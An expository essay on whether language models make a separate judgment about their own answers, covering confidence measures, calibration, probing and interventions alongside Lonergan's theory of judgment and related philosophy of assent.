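# Do language models perform a separate act of judgment over their own outputs?

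## How a language model produces an answer, and what might count as judging it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing until it predicts well what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user can ask such a model a question and then ask it whether its answer is true. It is not obvious that the model does anything different in kind when it handles the second request.

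An invented example makes the problem concrete. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40, and it answers "Sydney". The user asks whether that is correct, and the model says "No". (Current models get this question right; the numbers are there for the arithmetic.)

On one reading, the model examined its own answer and rejected it. That would be a judgment, which means affirming or denying that a candidate answer, one the model has produced but not yet affirmed or denied, is true. The distinction between judging an answer and producing or understanding it is central to the philosopher Bernard Lonergan's account of knowing. On the other reading, the model continued a short text with "Sydney", and then did the same kind of thing again, continuing a longer text that now contained "Sydney" and a question about it with "No".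 Plenty of writing corrects this mistake, so "No" may be a likely continuation whether or not anything inside the model examined the answer. The conversation alone fits both readings, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works and what researchers can measure in it.

### From text to answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The 0.55 for "Sydney" is a token probability of this sort, if the word is a single token. For an answer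 of several tokens the probabilities multiply:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities, which add up instead.

Greedy choice picks the most probable token every time, so it would yield "Sydney" on every run. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Canberra" would appear in about 40 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw; at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "Sydney" would rise to about 0.65. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy choice maximises only the probability of the next token. It can therefore miss the most probable phrase. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another opening token has probability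 0.4 and a continuation at 0.9. Greedy choice takes the first token and ends with a phrase of probability 0.30, although the other phrase had 0.36. For this reason, it can be misleading to say that a model "preferred" the answer it gave.

To get from the text to the probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of a dozen to more than a hundred layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes each layer as adding its results to a running total. Some of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The result is a grid of internal activations, one for every layer at every position. The model computes the probabilities for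 the next token from the final layer's activation at the last position.

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier text. So nothing the model computes at the word "Sydney" can depend on the question "Is that correct?", which comes afterwards. If the activations at "Sydney" already carry information about whether the answer is right, the model computed that information without being asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) build on this fact in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they ask whether a model works out its confidence only when a prompt calls for it, or does so while answering and stores the result.

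A model that reads its answer back as part of a prompt ends up in exactly the internal state it had when it wrote the answer, provided the text up to that point is the same. It has no private memory of having written "Sydney". But every later position can still access the activations that produced the 0.55, so a model that says "No" could in principle be drawing on its earlier uncertainty.

Developers make ordinary chat models by taking a model that continues text and training it further, on example conversations and human preferences, to respond to requests. Reasoning models have had additional training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning replied "sugar cube", while a reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared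 them and chose the bean. The model generated this comparison token by token, like the rest of its text, so although it looks a good deal like judging, the puzzle about "No" arises again for each step in the chain.

### Four quantities that pass for a judgment

People use "a model's judgment of its answer" to mean quite different things. The simplest is the probability of the answer itself, 0.55 in the example. It takes no extra computation, and it is the same number that was used to select "Sydney", so it is poor evidence of any further act. For longer answers, it also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, scored multiple-choice options both by the sum of their log-probabilities and by the average per token, because the sum tends to penalise long options.

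Verbal confidence is a model's own statement of how sure it is, such as "80%" or "almost certain". The model generates it as text, and the wording of the request strongly affects it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. When they asked for one of five labels instead, the new ranking of the answers was only weakly correlated with the first (0.13, where 1 means identical rankings).

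A verdict is the yes, no or score that a model gives when asked whether an answer is correct. If the model that wrote the answer also gives the verdict, it serves as its own validator. In Phalod's method, the model is given the question and its answer and asked to reply "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of both words. If the model in the example gave "No" 0.72 and "Yes" 0.18, the same calculation would give "Sydney" a score of 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. So the same answer has a probability of 0.55 when the model produces it and a score of 0.20 when the model reviews it. Both figures come from token probabilities, but the model was continuing different text in each case.

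Verifiers are models or programs built to score answers, and they are often separate from the model that wrote the answers. Reward models are similar and common. Barolo describes them as separate networks, trained on people's rankings of responses, that take in a request and a response and output one number. That number estimates how much people would prefer the response, and people may prefer a response that is false. When the scorer is a different network, its score is not evidence that the answering model judged anything.

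Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities may match its success rate while its stated confidence does not, or the other way round. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) in the Qwen models between stated confidence and the other signals they measured, which were agreement among repeated answers and readings of the model's activations.

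### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways to measure how good a confidence signal is, and a small example can illustrate both. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five of its answers, and four of those are right. It states 0.8 on the other five, and two of those are right.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

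ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, each with half the weight, so the ECE is 0.25. The model is overconfident.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

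Changing the stated numbers while leaving the answers alone brings out the difference:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.8 on five (two right) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.4 on the others | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row adapts an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). A model that reports its average success rate every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which answers are right. Something close to this happens in practice. On 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues could compare their signals directly, verbal confidence (after rescaling) was better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled answers, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers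 from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For one of their signals, it was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

Discrimination is better evidence of judgment than calibration is, because a judgment concerns a particular answer rather than answers in general. But discrimination can also come from ordinary generation. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for verbal confidence on trivia questions, but 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer, which is available before anyone asks the model for an assessment. Good calibration can come from ordinary generation too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had no chat training, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when confidence is measured as the share of samples that agree, even though the models were trained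 only to predict the next token.

Verdicts performed unevenly in Phalod's comparison. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the average log-probability of its answers. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the much smaller TinyLlama's verdicts scored 0.36, compared with 0.56 for the average log-probability, and the model tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. Part of the verdicts' advantage on the hard questions also comes from the choice of baseline, because the plain sum of log-probabilities was often a stronger baseline than the average.

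Across published work on factual questions, Yona and colleagues find AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well above chance but still crude. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5% by not answering.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

Researchers can also study the model's activations instead of its words. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from the activations. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher collects the activations at a chosen layer and position for many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of new answers, the activations contain information about correctness.

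The model may not use that information, though early work largely assumed it did, as Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers*. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that is only correlated with the property, or it may read information that later layers never use. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, so careful studies train a second one on random labels for comparison. Ghosh and colleagues' results illustrate the first problem. They trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes succeeded in very early layers. But in nine of eleven cases, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the early signal may have reflected the question's wording rather than the model's knowledge.

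A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, and it can miss information that the model does use. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from final-layer activations, even though changing those activations no longer affected the output. In middle layers, changing the activations flipped the output, even though probes recovered little. Language models show the first pattern too. Kumaran and colleagues could read correctness at positions where their interventions had no effect on stated confidence.

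Researchers therefore need interventions, in which they change the activations and watch the output. One kind removes information by subtracting the component of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. Another, patching, copies an activation from one run into another. In the Australian example, one could replace the activation just after "Sydney" with the one just after a correct answer and see whether "No" changes to "Yes". A third kind, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations at a chosen strength. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, obtained such a direction by subtracting the average activation on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. Adding it made Gemma 3 27B decline fewer questions and subtracting it made the model decline more, an effect on behavior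 that a probe alone could not have shown.

Interventions also have limitations, which Barez and colleagues describe. If removing information changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Patching tests only the layer and position the researcher chose. Steering can disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another. A successful intervention is good evidence that something at that location influences the output, but it doesn't establish whether that something is an evaluation of the answer or, as a first-order account of confidence would have it, the same signal that selected the answer.

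## Judgment in Lonergan's account of knowing

Whether a signal inside a model is an evaluation of its answer depends partly on what an evaluation is. Bernard Lonergan (1904–1984), a Canadian Jesuit philosopher and theologian, gave an unusually detailed answer for human beings. In the ninth and tenth chapters of his main book, *Insight* (1957), which deal with judgment, he tried to specify what a person has to grasp before a "yes" is more than a guess.

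### Three levels and two kinds of question

In *Cognitional Structure*, first published in 1964, Lonergan (1988) describes knowing as a whole with unlike parts, much as a car needs both an engine and tyres. The parts, which he also calls levels, are experience, understanding and judgment. Experience supplies data, such as sights and sounds. Understanding uses what Lonergan calls an insight to find a pattern or an explanation in the data, and then formulates it. Judgment affirms or denies that the result is correct.

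In *Bernard Lonergan and Education*, Meynell gives the example of a person who sees a neighbour's expression, grasps that the neighbour may be angry, and then affirms that he is. The insight can be mistaken, since the neighbour may be pretending or his face may naturally look that way.

None of the levels is knowledge by itself. Lonergan calls seeing without understanding "mere gaping", and he thinks it arrogant to judge what one does not understand. Someone who understood ideas but never judged them could not tell astronomy from astrology, since a false theory can be consistent. *Lonergan and Hume II* (1982) states that coherence is necessary for truth but not sufficient. A person can reject an incoherent idea on logical grounds alone, but must still ask whether a coherent one is true.

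Questions carry a person from one level to the next. *The Notion of Judgment*, a draft of the ninth chapter of *Insight*, sorts them into two kinds. Questions for intelligence, such as "What is it?" and "Why?", ask for an explanation, and "yes" is no answer to them. Questions for reflection, such as "Is it so?", call for a yes or a no. Lonergan's example is the logarithm of the square root of minus one. If someone asks whether there is one, "yes" is right, and "no" is wrong but makes sense. If someone asks what it is, neither word makes sense, and the answer has to show which power of the base gives the square root of minus one. (With the base e, the power iπ/2 does.)

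In the exchange about Australia's capital, "What is the capital?" is a question for intelligence, and "Is that correct?" is a question for reflection. But Lonergan uses "question" to mean an attitude of the inquiring or critical mind, which may never be put into words. A user who types "Is that correct?" supplies only the words, and whether the model has anything that corresponds to the attitude is a separate question.

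### What a "yes" adds

People can affirm a proposition or merely consider it. A writer normally affirms what he writes, while his reader may neither affirm nor deny it. The proposition is the same in both cases, so the difference must be in the act. Gottlob Frege made a similar distinction between grasping a thought and judging it true, and Descartes and Spinoza disagreed over whether anyone can grasp a claim without accepting it.

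Lonergan takes the judgment "I am writing" as an example. Nearly all of its content comes from the question "Am I writing?", and he calls this borrowed content. The judgment's own contribution, its proper content, is "Yes". It also borrows, from the reflection that led to it, an implicit claim that the answer is certainly true or only probably true. A judgment therefore affirms or denies an idea the person already had, without adding a new one, and so completes one step in learning about the world.

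On an older view, to judge that the king is dead is to join the concept of the king to the concept of being dead. *On Judging* objects that judgment would then add nothing to knowledge, and that knowing would be little more than forming concepts. Someone who merely wonders whether the king is dead has already joined the two concepts, and Lonergan's distinction helps to explain what the older view leaves out.

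Because the proper content of a judgment is only a "yes" or "no", an observer can learn very little from a verdict such as the "No" about Sydney. The word would be the same whether it came from weighing evidence or from habit.

*The Notion of Judgment* also describes judging as a personal commitment. Lonergan quotes La Rochefoucauld's remark that everyone complains of his memory but no one of his judgment. People don't regard a bad memory as their own fault. A bad judgment is harder to excuse because the person didn't have to answer "yes" or "no". They could have said "probably" or "I don't know", drawn a distinction, or replaced the question with a better one. Some ways of collecting verdicts from models remove these options. Phalod's score, for example, compares only the probabilities of "True" and "False", so a model can register "I don't know" only through a score near 0.5.

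### What a judgment rests on

Lonergan places an act of reflective understanding between the question "Is it so?" and the answer. This act is an insight, like the one that yields an explanation, but it concerns whether the evidence is sufficient. According to Doran's *Introductory Lecture* (2003), a person first grasps whether the conditions for a judgment hold, this grasp grounds a yes or a no, and the judgment follows.

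Lonergan calls a claim that nobody has yet affirmed a "conditioned". It is true only if certain conditions hold, and some link connects it to them. Once a person grasps the claim, the link and the fact that the conditions hold, Lonergan calls the claim "virtually unconditioned". He uses "virtually" because the claim, unlike something with no conditions at all, has conditions that happen to hold.

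In the simple deduction "If A, then B; A; therefore B", the conclusion B is the conditioned, "if A, then B" is the link, and A fulfils the condition. But someone also has to judge whether A and the link are true, and arguments cannot go back forever. So Lonergan needs some judgments that rest on something other than earlier judgments.

In chapter 10 of *Insight*, Lonergan describes a man who leaves a tidy home and returns to find smashed windows, water on the floor and smoke in the air. The man judges only that something happened. He has two sets of data, his home as he remembers it and as he now finds it, and he refers both to the same home by a direct insight. The claim that something happened is the conditioned, and the two sets of data fulfil its conditions. The claim is linked to its conditions by what Lonergan calls the notion of knowing change, which is that to know a thing has changed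 is to grasp the same thing in different data at different times. In the reflective act, the man grasps that the claim, the link and the data are together enough for him to answer "yes" to whether something happened.

In Lonergan's draft, the man never states the premise that if this is the same home, and what he sees differs from what he remembers, then something has happened. This way of judging operates before anyone analyses it, and Lonergan thinks that it generally works no better afterwards. On this view, a person can judge well without stating an argument. It also seems that someone can recite a valid argument without grasping that it is sufficient. A reasoning model's chain of thought is a stated argument, so a model could likewise produce one without grasping that it is sufficient.

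The role of the link separates Lonergan from those who think that people verify a claim simply by attending to data. Lonergan (1972), in *Insight Revisited*, replies that they have to find data that fit a hypothesis. Smoke and broken glass support nothing in particular until something connects them to a claim. He applies the same analysis to quite different judgments:

| Claim | Link | What fulfils the conditions |
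|---|---|---|
| B | If A, then B | A |
| Something happened at home | A thing that presents different data at different times has changed | The home as remembered and the home as found |
| A statement that is true by definition | The rules for combining meanings into a sentence | The definitions of its terms |
| An explanation is correct | An explanation is correct if no further pertinent questions remain | The absence of such questions |

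### When no further questions remain

The last row covers most everyday judgments. Suppose the man goes on to conclude that there was a fire. Any fire is out by now, so he cannot see one and has to decide whether a fire is the right explanation for the smoke and water. Lonergan's criterion is whether any further pertinent questions remain, meaning questions whose answers could lead him to revise the explanation. Examples are whether the water came from fire hoses or a burst pipe, and whether the smoke is drifting in from next door.

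The criterion requires that no such questions remain, not just that none occur to the person. He may miss them because he is tired or wants the matter closed, and a judgment made in that state is rash. Lonergan also describes the opposite fault of holding back because a further question is always conceivable. If in fact none remains, the explanation is correct, and continued hesitation is indecision.

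People learn to avoid both faults through what Lonergan calls a self-correcting process. Their insights raise further questions, and the answers bring new insights that add to or correct the earlier ones. In time they know the subject well enough to tell when an explanation is complete, which a newcomer cannot do, however intelligent.

In a paragraph he crossed out of the draft, Lonergan distinguished judging from guessing. He wrote that a good guesser is regularly right, but by "venturing beyond the evidence". If so, a high success rate does not establish that a person or a model has judged, because a skilled guesser would have one too. A model's accuracy is still a reason to investigate how it reaches its verdicts.

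### Newman and Locke on whether assent has degrees

Lonergan drew part of this account from the English theologian John Henry Newman. As a student, Lonergan read the theoretical parts of Newman's *Grammar of Assent* (1870) several times. Its opening chapter, *Modes of holding and apprehending Propositions*, distinguishes doubt, inference and assent, and illustrates them with the claim that free trade benefits the poorer classes. To doubt the claim is to be unable to accept or reject it. To infer it is to hold that free trade must be a benefit, given certain premises. To assent to it is to hold that free trade is a benefit, without reference to any premises.

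For Newman, inference is therefore conditional and assent is unconditional. He adds that inference does not require understanding. Anyone can infer "x is z" from "x is y" and "y is z", whatever the letters stand for, but nobody can assent to "x is z" without knowing something about what x or z means.

In a later chapter, *Assent considered as Unconditional*, Newman writes that if assent merely repeats inference, philosophers should stop using the word "assent". If it is a separate act, it should sometimes occur without inference and sometimes be missing when inference is present, and he thinks both happen. People keep beliefs long after they have forgotten their reasons, and they lose beliefs although the old reasons still seem good. Prejudice stops them from accepting proofs. A sound but weak argument often produces no assent at all, rather than a small amount in proportion to its strength.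 A mathematician who has repeatedly checked a long, difficult proof may withhold assent until others confirm the result, though their confirmation adds nothing to his perception of the proof.

Some of these cases are weaker than they look. The mathematician's colleagues do give him new evidence, because their agreement makes it less likely that he overlooked a mistake. People who still hold a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it may only be remembering conclusions longer than arguments. The method is still sound, and it doesn't depend on consciousness, so researchers can use it to test whether a model's verdict ever changes without a change in the signal that selected its answer, or the reverse.

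Newman called the ability to reach certainty from many probabilities that no formal argument can fully capture the "illative sense". Lonergan recalled, "His illative sense later became my reflective act of understanding". Lonergan gave it a structure, consisting of a claim, its conditions and a link between them, and tied judgment more closely to its grounds. In Newman's account, assent can persist after its reasons are gone or fail to follow from them. For Lonergan, someone who says "yes" without grasping sufficient grounds is guessing or being rash.

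In the later chapter, Newman argued against John Locke, who held in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that assent comes in degrees, from full confidence down to conjecture and distrust, and that its degree ought to match the strength of the evidence. Newman replied that only inference has degrees, and that a person who thinks a claim probable assents completely to the claim that it is probable. He also thought Locke was inconsistent to condemn any assurance that goes beyond the proofs while accepting that people treat some highly probable claims as if they had been demonstrated.

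The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price reviewed the dispute in one of his Gifford Lectures. In *Degrees of Assent*, he grants that the inconsistency is real and that recognising reasons for a claim differs from assenting to it, but he denies that this shows assent has no degrees. Someone fairly confident of fine weather tomorrow will study maps, fill the car with petrol and look for his field glasses, even though he isn't sure of it. Newman would say this person has some doubt and Locke would say he has considerable confidence, but Price thinks they would be measuring the same state on different scales.

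Price concludes that Locke is closer to the truth than Newman on most of the disputed points, though he suspects that the disagreement is partly about words. He argues that, on Newman's view, people with good but inconclusive evidence would have to either suspend judgment or commit themselves without reserve, and the commitment would be unreasonable, whereas people actually do something in between.

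Price's argument is less damaging to Lonergan, who allows a person to answer "probably". The certainty a person implicitly claims for a yes or no comes in degrees, though the yes or no itself does not. Lonergan describes this probability as "not a frequency but a quality of judgment", so calibration does not test it.

A confidence measurement alone cannot settle this dispute, and what it shows depends on who is right. If Locke is right, assent may be just a level of confidence that follows the evidence, with no further act to look for. If Newman or Lonergan is right, the same level of confidence might reflect only the strength of the reasons, with the act of accepting the claim still to come.

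### Whether the theory can be tested

Lonergan asks readers to test his theory on themselves. He describes the first eight chapters of *Insight* as "five-finger exercises" in noticing what happens when one understands something, and in the eleventh he asks the reader to find out whether he is himself a knower. *Lonergan's Theory of Knowledge and the Social Sciences* acknowledges that this reliance on introspection is unfashionable among behaviourist psychologists and analytical philosophers. It cites Patrick McGrath's charge that the whole account is language gone "on holiday", Wittgenstein's phrase for words used outside their ordinary contexts.

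Lonergan admits that the evidence is hard to collect. Anyone can compare seeing with not seeing by opening and closing their eyes, but nobody can turn insights on and off like that, and most people are baffled when asked what understanding is. People could easily misdescribe acts that are so hard to observe. For example, a person who feels that he first understood a claim and then accepted it may be dividing up one continuous process after the fact.

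Some of the evidence is public. The two kinds of question differ in ordinary language, and Newman's examples include behaviour that other people can observe. But having two kinds of question shows only that there are two kinds of answer. A single process could produce both, as may be the case in language models.

Lonergan's followers also argue that nobody can consistently deny the theory that people come to know things by attending to evidence, understanding it and judging. Meynell considers someone who denies it. Either she does so because her view best accounts for the evidence, in which case she has just used those abilities, or she has no such reason, and there is little point in listening to her. This is a good argument that people who reason with one another make judgments, but a much weaker one that judging is a distinct act. A follower of Locke could agree that she weighed the evidence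 and reached a conclusion, and add that her conclusion was simply the degree of confidence at which the weighing ended.

Lonergan also has to explain who decides which questions are pertinent. In a passage he crossed out of the draft, he leaves the decision to people who know the field, such as mathematicians in mathematics and people of common sense in practical matters. This is nearly circular, because competent people are those with enough correct insights, and it takes competence to tell which insights are correct. Lonergan answers that learning corrects itself over time, so nobody needs a guarantee at the start.

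That answer is reasonable, but experts can still share blind spots. Lonergan's draft quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die. Those opponents were experts, yet they would not take seriously a pertinent question that remained.

Suppose the man returning home had instead walked into a neighbour's house that looks just like his own. He remembers tidy rooms, sees damaged ones, and judges that something happened to his home. The pertinent question of whether this is his house remains, but it doesn't occur to him, and everything seems the same to him as in the original story. So the criterion explains what makes a judgment correct better than it helps someone decide whether to make one. It also means that two people can perform what feels like the same act when only one of them has grasped sufficient grounds.

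### The role of consciousness

Lonergan holds that judging is conscious, by which he means that a person experiences his own acts of judging while he performs them, without having to watch himself judge. He compares this to spectators at a parade, who are present to themselves as they watch and do not have to join the parade to become so. Self-knowledge also requires a person to attend to his own acts, understand them and judge that he has understood them correctly, so a person can judge consciously all his life without knowing what judging is.

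For Lonergan, therefore, someone who judges that Canberra is the capital of Australia is judging something about Australia, whoever proposed the answer. Judging one's own answer requires no special act of looking inward. Someone who judges that they were unsure when answering is judging something about themselves. A model that accurately reported its own uncertainty would be doing something closer to this, and making the report would not by itself be affirming or denying the answer.

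Consciousness has two roles in Lonergan's theory. Readers are supposed to check his description of knowing against what they are conscious of, so they can verify his account of judging only if judging is conscious. Consciousness is also part of how he thinks knowing develops. He writes that each step calls forth the next "consciously, intelligently, rationally", in contrast to "the blindness of natural process". A person making a judgment is aware of needing sufficient evidence and judges because he grasps that he has it.

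However, the definition of the virtually unconditioned includes only a claim, its conditions, the link between them and the fact that the conditions hold. Because it doesn't mention consciousness, researchers could look for a process in a model that checks whether an answer's conditions hold, without first settling whether a machine that lacks consciousness can judge. Such a check would still fall short of human judgment as Lonergan describes it, because a person says "yes" on grounds that he is aware of grasping.

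## Whether one can grasp a claim without accepting it

Lonergan and Newman both assume that a person can have a claim in mind before saying "yes" or "no" to it. People seem to do this when they read that armadillos like soft cheese and wonder whether it's true. But some philosophers argue that forming a claim already commits the thinker to it, and some psychologists have evidence that people briefly believe whatever they understand. If people can't consider a claim without accepting it, affirming it may not be a separate act.

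### Frege's three steps and Geach's argument

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and expressing that judgment in an assertion. A juror may understand a charge on Monday, conclude on Friday that it is true, and tell nobody until the judge asks. Schmitz and Mras explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on this dispute, that Frege marked the second step with a vertical line, the "judgment stroke", which he put in front of a formula to show that he was affirming it and not just writing it down.

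The British philosopher Peter Geach argues in *Assertion* (1965) that Frege had to invent a sign for assertion because ordinary language has no reliable one. The phrase "it is true that" is not enough to mark a claim as asserted, because someone who says "if it is true that the museum is open, we should go" has not affirmed that the museum is open.

Geach's main argument, which he credits to Frege, concerns this inference: "If the museum is open, the café is open. The museum is open. So the café is open."

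1. The inference is valid.
2. It is valid only if "the museum is open" means the same thing both times. Otherwise it would trade on an ambiguity.
3. Someone who asserts the first sentence does not thereby assert that the museum is open.
4. Someone who asserts the second sentence does.
5. So a person can have the same claim in mind with or without affirming it, and affirming it is not part of what the claim means.

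The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that the words after "if" make a statement, just as a licence to export bicycles is not a bicycle. Geach replies that the problem is the word "statement", which suggests that somebody is stating something. He prefers "proposition", meaning a form of words used to put something forward for consideration. He also points out that a sentence with "or", such as "The museum is open or the café is open", is true if at least one part is true. Each part must therefore be true or false, even though the speaker asserts neither.

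Geach makes a similar point about denial. "If the museum is not open, we will go to the park" contains a negation, but the speaker has not rejected the claim that the museum is open. Logic therefore needs a sign for negation that does not express rejection. Geach thinks that, with such a sign, rejecting a claim can just be asserting its negation. He extends this to belief. Christians and Muslims have called each other unbelievers, but in his view each group holds beliefs that contradict the other's, and neither has a special attitude of unbelief.

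This is a strong argument that affirmation is not part of a claim's content, but it doesn't show that people first grasp a claim and then perform another act to affirm it. Geach considers the possibility that a thought is affirmed automatically unless it occurs inside a larger thought, such as one beginning with "if". He calls this a neat solution but doesn't insist on it, and he notes that it is compatible with his argument.

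### The view that forming a claim already commits the thinker

The American philosopher Peter Hanks denies that there is any neutral act of grasping a claim. His argument, as Schmitz and Mras present it, starts from an old puzzle about why "Frank closed the door" is more than the list "Frank, closing, door". Scott Soames, also an American philosopher, answers that a thinker joins the items by predicating one of another, which means attributing a property to a thing. Soames holds that this act is neutral and that judging the result true is a further step.

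Hanks objects that a neutral act of predication could not be true or false. A thinker can be right or wrong about Frank only by taking a position on what Frank did, and someone who leaves the matter open has not taken one. Since predicating does produce something true or false, Hanks concludes that it must already commit the thinker.

A defender of Frege could reply that the claim can be false even if nobody is wrong. Geach's sentences with "or" support this reply, because each part must be true or false even though the speaker is committed to neither.

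Conditionals are the main difficulty for Hanks. A person who says "If Frank closed the door, the room is dark" attributes closing the door to Frank without being committed to the claim that he did it. Hanks answers that "if" creates a context that cancels the commitment. His critics object that if commitment turns the list into a claim, cancelling it should leave only the list, and if the claim survives, commitment was not needed to form it. Hanks has since conceded that "cancel" is misleading, because a conditional contains more than the bare claim, not less, but he still holds that predicating joins the items even in a conditional.

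The philosopher François Recanati tries to repair Hanks's view by distinguishing two kinds of force. In "If it rains, the streets get wet", the second half has the form of an assertion, while in "If it rains, close the door!" it has the form of a command. Recanati thinks that this form can unite the parts of a claim even when the speaker does not accept it. His proposal avoids the difficulty, but it allows a person to indicate an assertion without making one, which seems to restore much of the separation that Hanks wanted to remove.

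### Locke on perceiving and assenting

Long before Hanks, many philosophers treated forming a claim and accepting it as one act. Geach called this a "monstrous and unholy union", and scholars disagree about whether John Locke held this view. Li (2025) argues in *Locke on Knowledge and Judgement* that he did, and that the view was not a mistake.

Locke defined knowledge as perceiving the agreement or disagreement of ideas, and a mental proposition as ideas that the mind puts together or separates while "perceiving, or judging of" their agreement. On the rival reading, a person first combines the ideas and then perceives that they agree. Li replies that this reverses Locke's order, because Locke's definition of a proposition already includes the perceiving. On Li's reading, a person who sees that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles forms the claim and knows it to be true in a single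 act. When people cannot see whether ideas agree, they may presume that the ideas do, which Locke calls judgment. Presuming also puts the ideas together, and no separate assent follows.

This makes it hard to explain how anyone can consider a claim without accepting or rejecting it. Locke mentions that people have the ideas of a square, a circle and equality, yet may never find a circle equal to a square. They can evidently still ask whether such a circle exists. Some scholars who accept the one-act reading suggest that considering a claim is a midpoint between assent and dissent. Li instead proposes that asking requires only the separate ideas and an interrogative sentence, not a neutral claim to be judged afterward.

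Locke may well have thought that, but it explains asking and answering less convincingly. A person who later says "no" must be answering the question that was asked, so the question and the answer must share something. The obvious candidate is the content that Frege and Geach separate from affirmation, and that Lonergan says a judgment borrows from its question.

### Descartes, Spinoza and the interruption experiments

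Descartes held that people understand an idea first and can then accept it, reject it or withhold assent. Spinoza thought that having an idea already involves affirming it, and that disbelief comes later, if at all. In the *Ethics*, he imagines a mind that perceives a winged horse and nothing else. The mind would believe the horse was present, because it would have no reason to doubt this.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza experimentally. They compare the mind to a library. Descartes's librarian reads each new book, then puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag hasn't been checked. Spinoza's librarian tags only fiction, so an unchecked novel looks just like nonfiction. Both librarians sort the books correctly if they have enough time, so their results differ only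 if they are interrupted.

In the first study, 35 students saw sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly gave the meanings of Hopi words. The words were nonsense. After most sentences, the screen showed "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students classified each sentence as true, false, seen without either label, or never seen.

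Interruption hardly affected accuracy on true sentences, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without a tone and 58% with one. For false sentences, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry. If people had no view until they finished checking, the tone should have lowered accuracy for both kinds of sentence.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because each student saw only two interrupted false sentences. The share of false sentences that students called true rose from 21% to 33%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students called 35% of the interrupted false sentences false and 33% true, so for about a third of them they must have chosen one of the other two options or not answered, which is closer to what Descartes's librarian would do with an untagged book.

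Gilbert and colleagues considered whether the students were just guessing "true" when they had forgotten. When students thought they had seen a sentence that had never appeared, they called it false more often than true (8% versus 3%), so they had no general habit of guessing "true".

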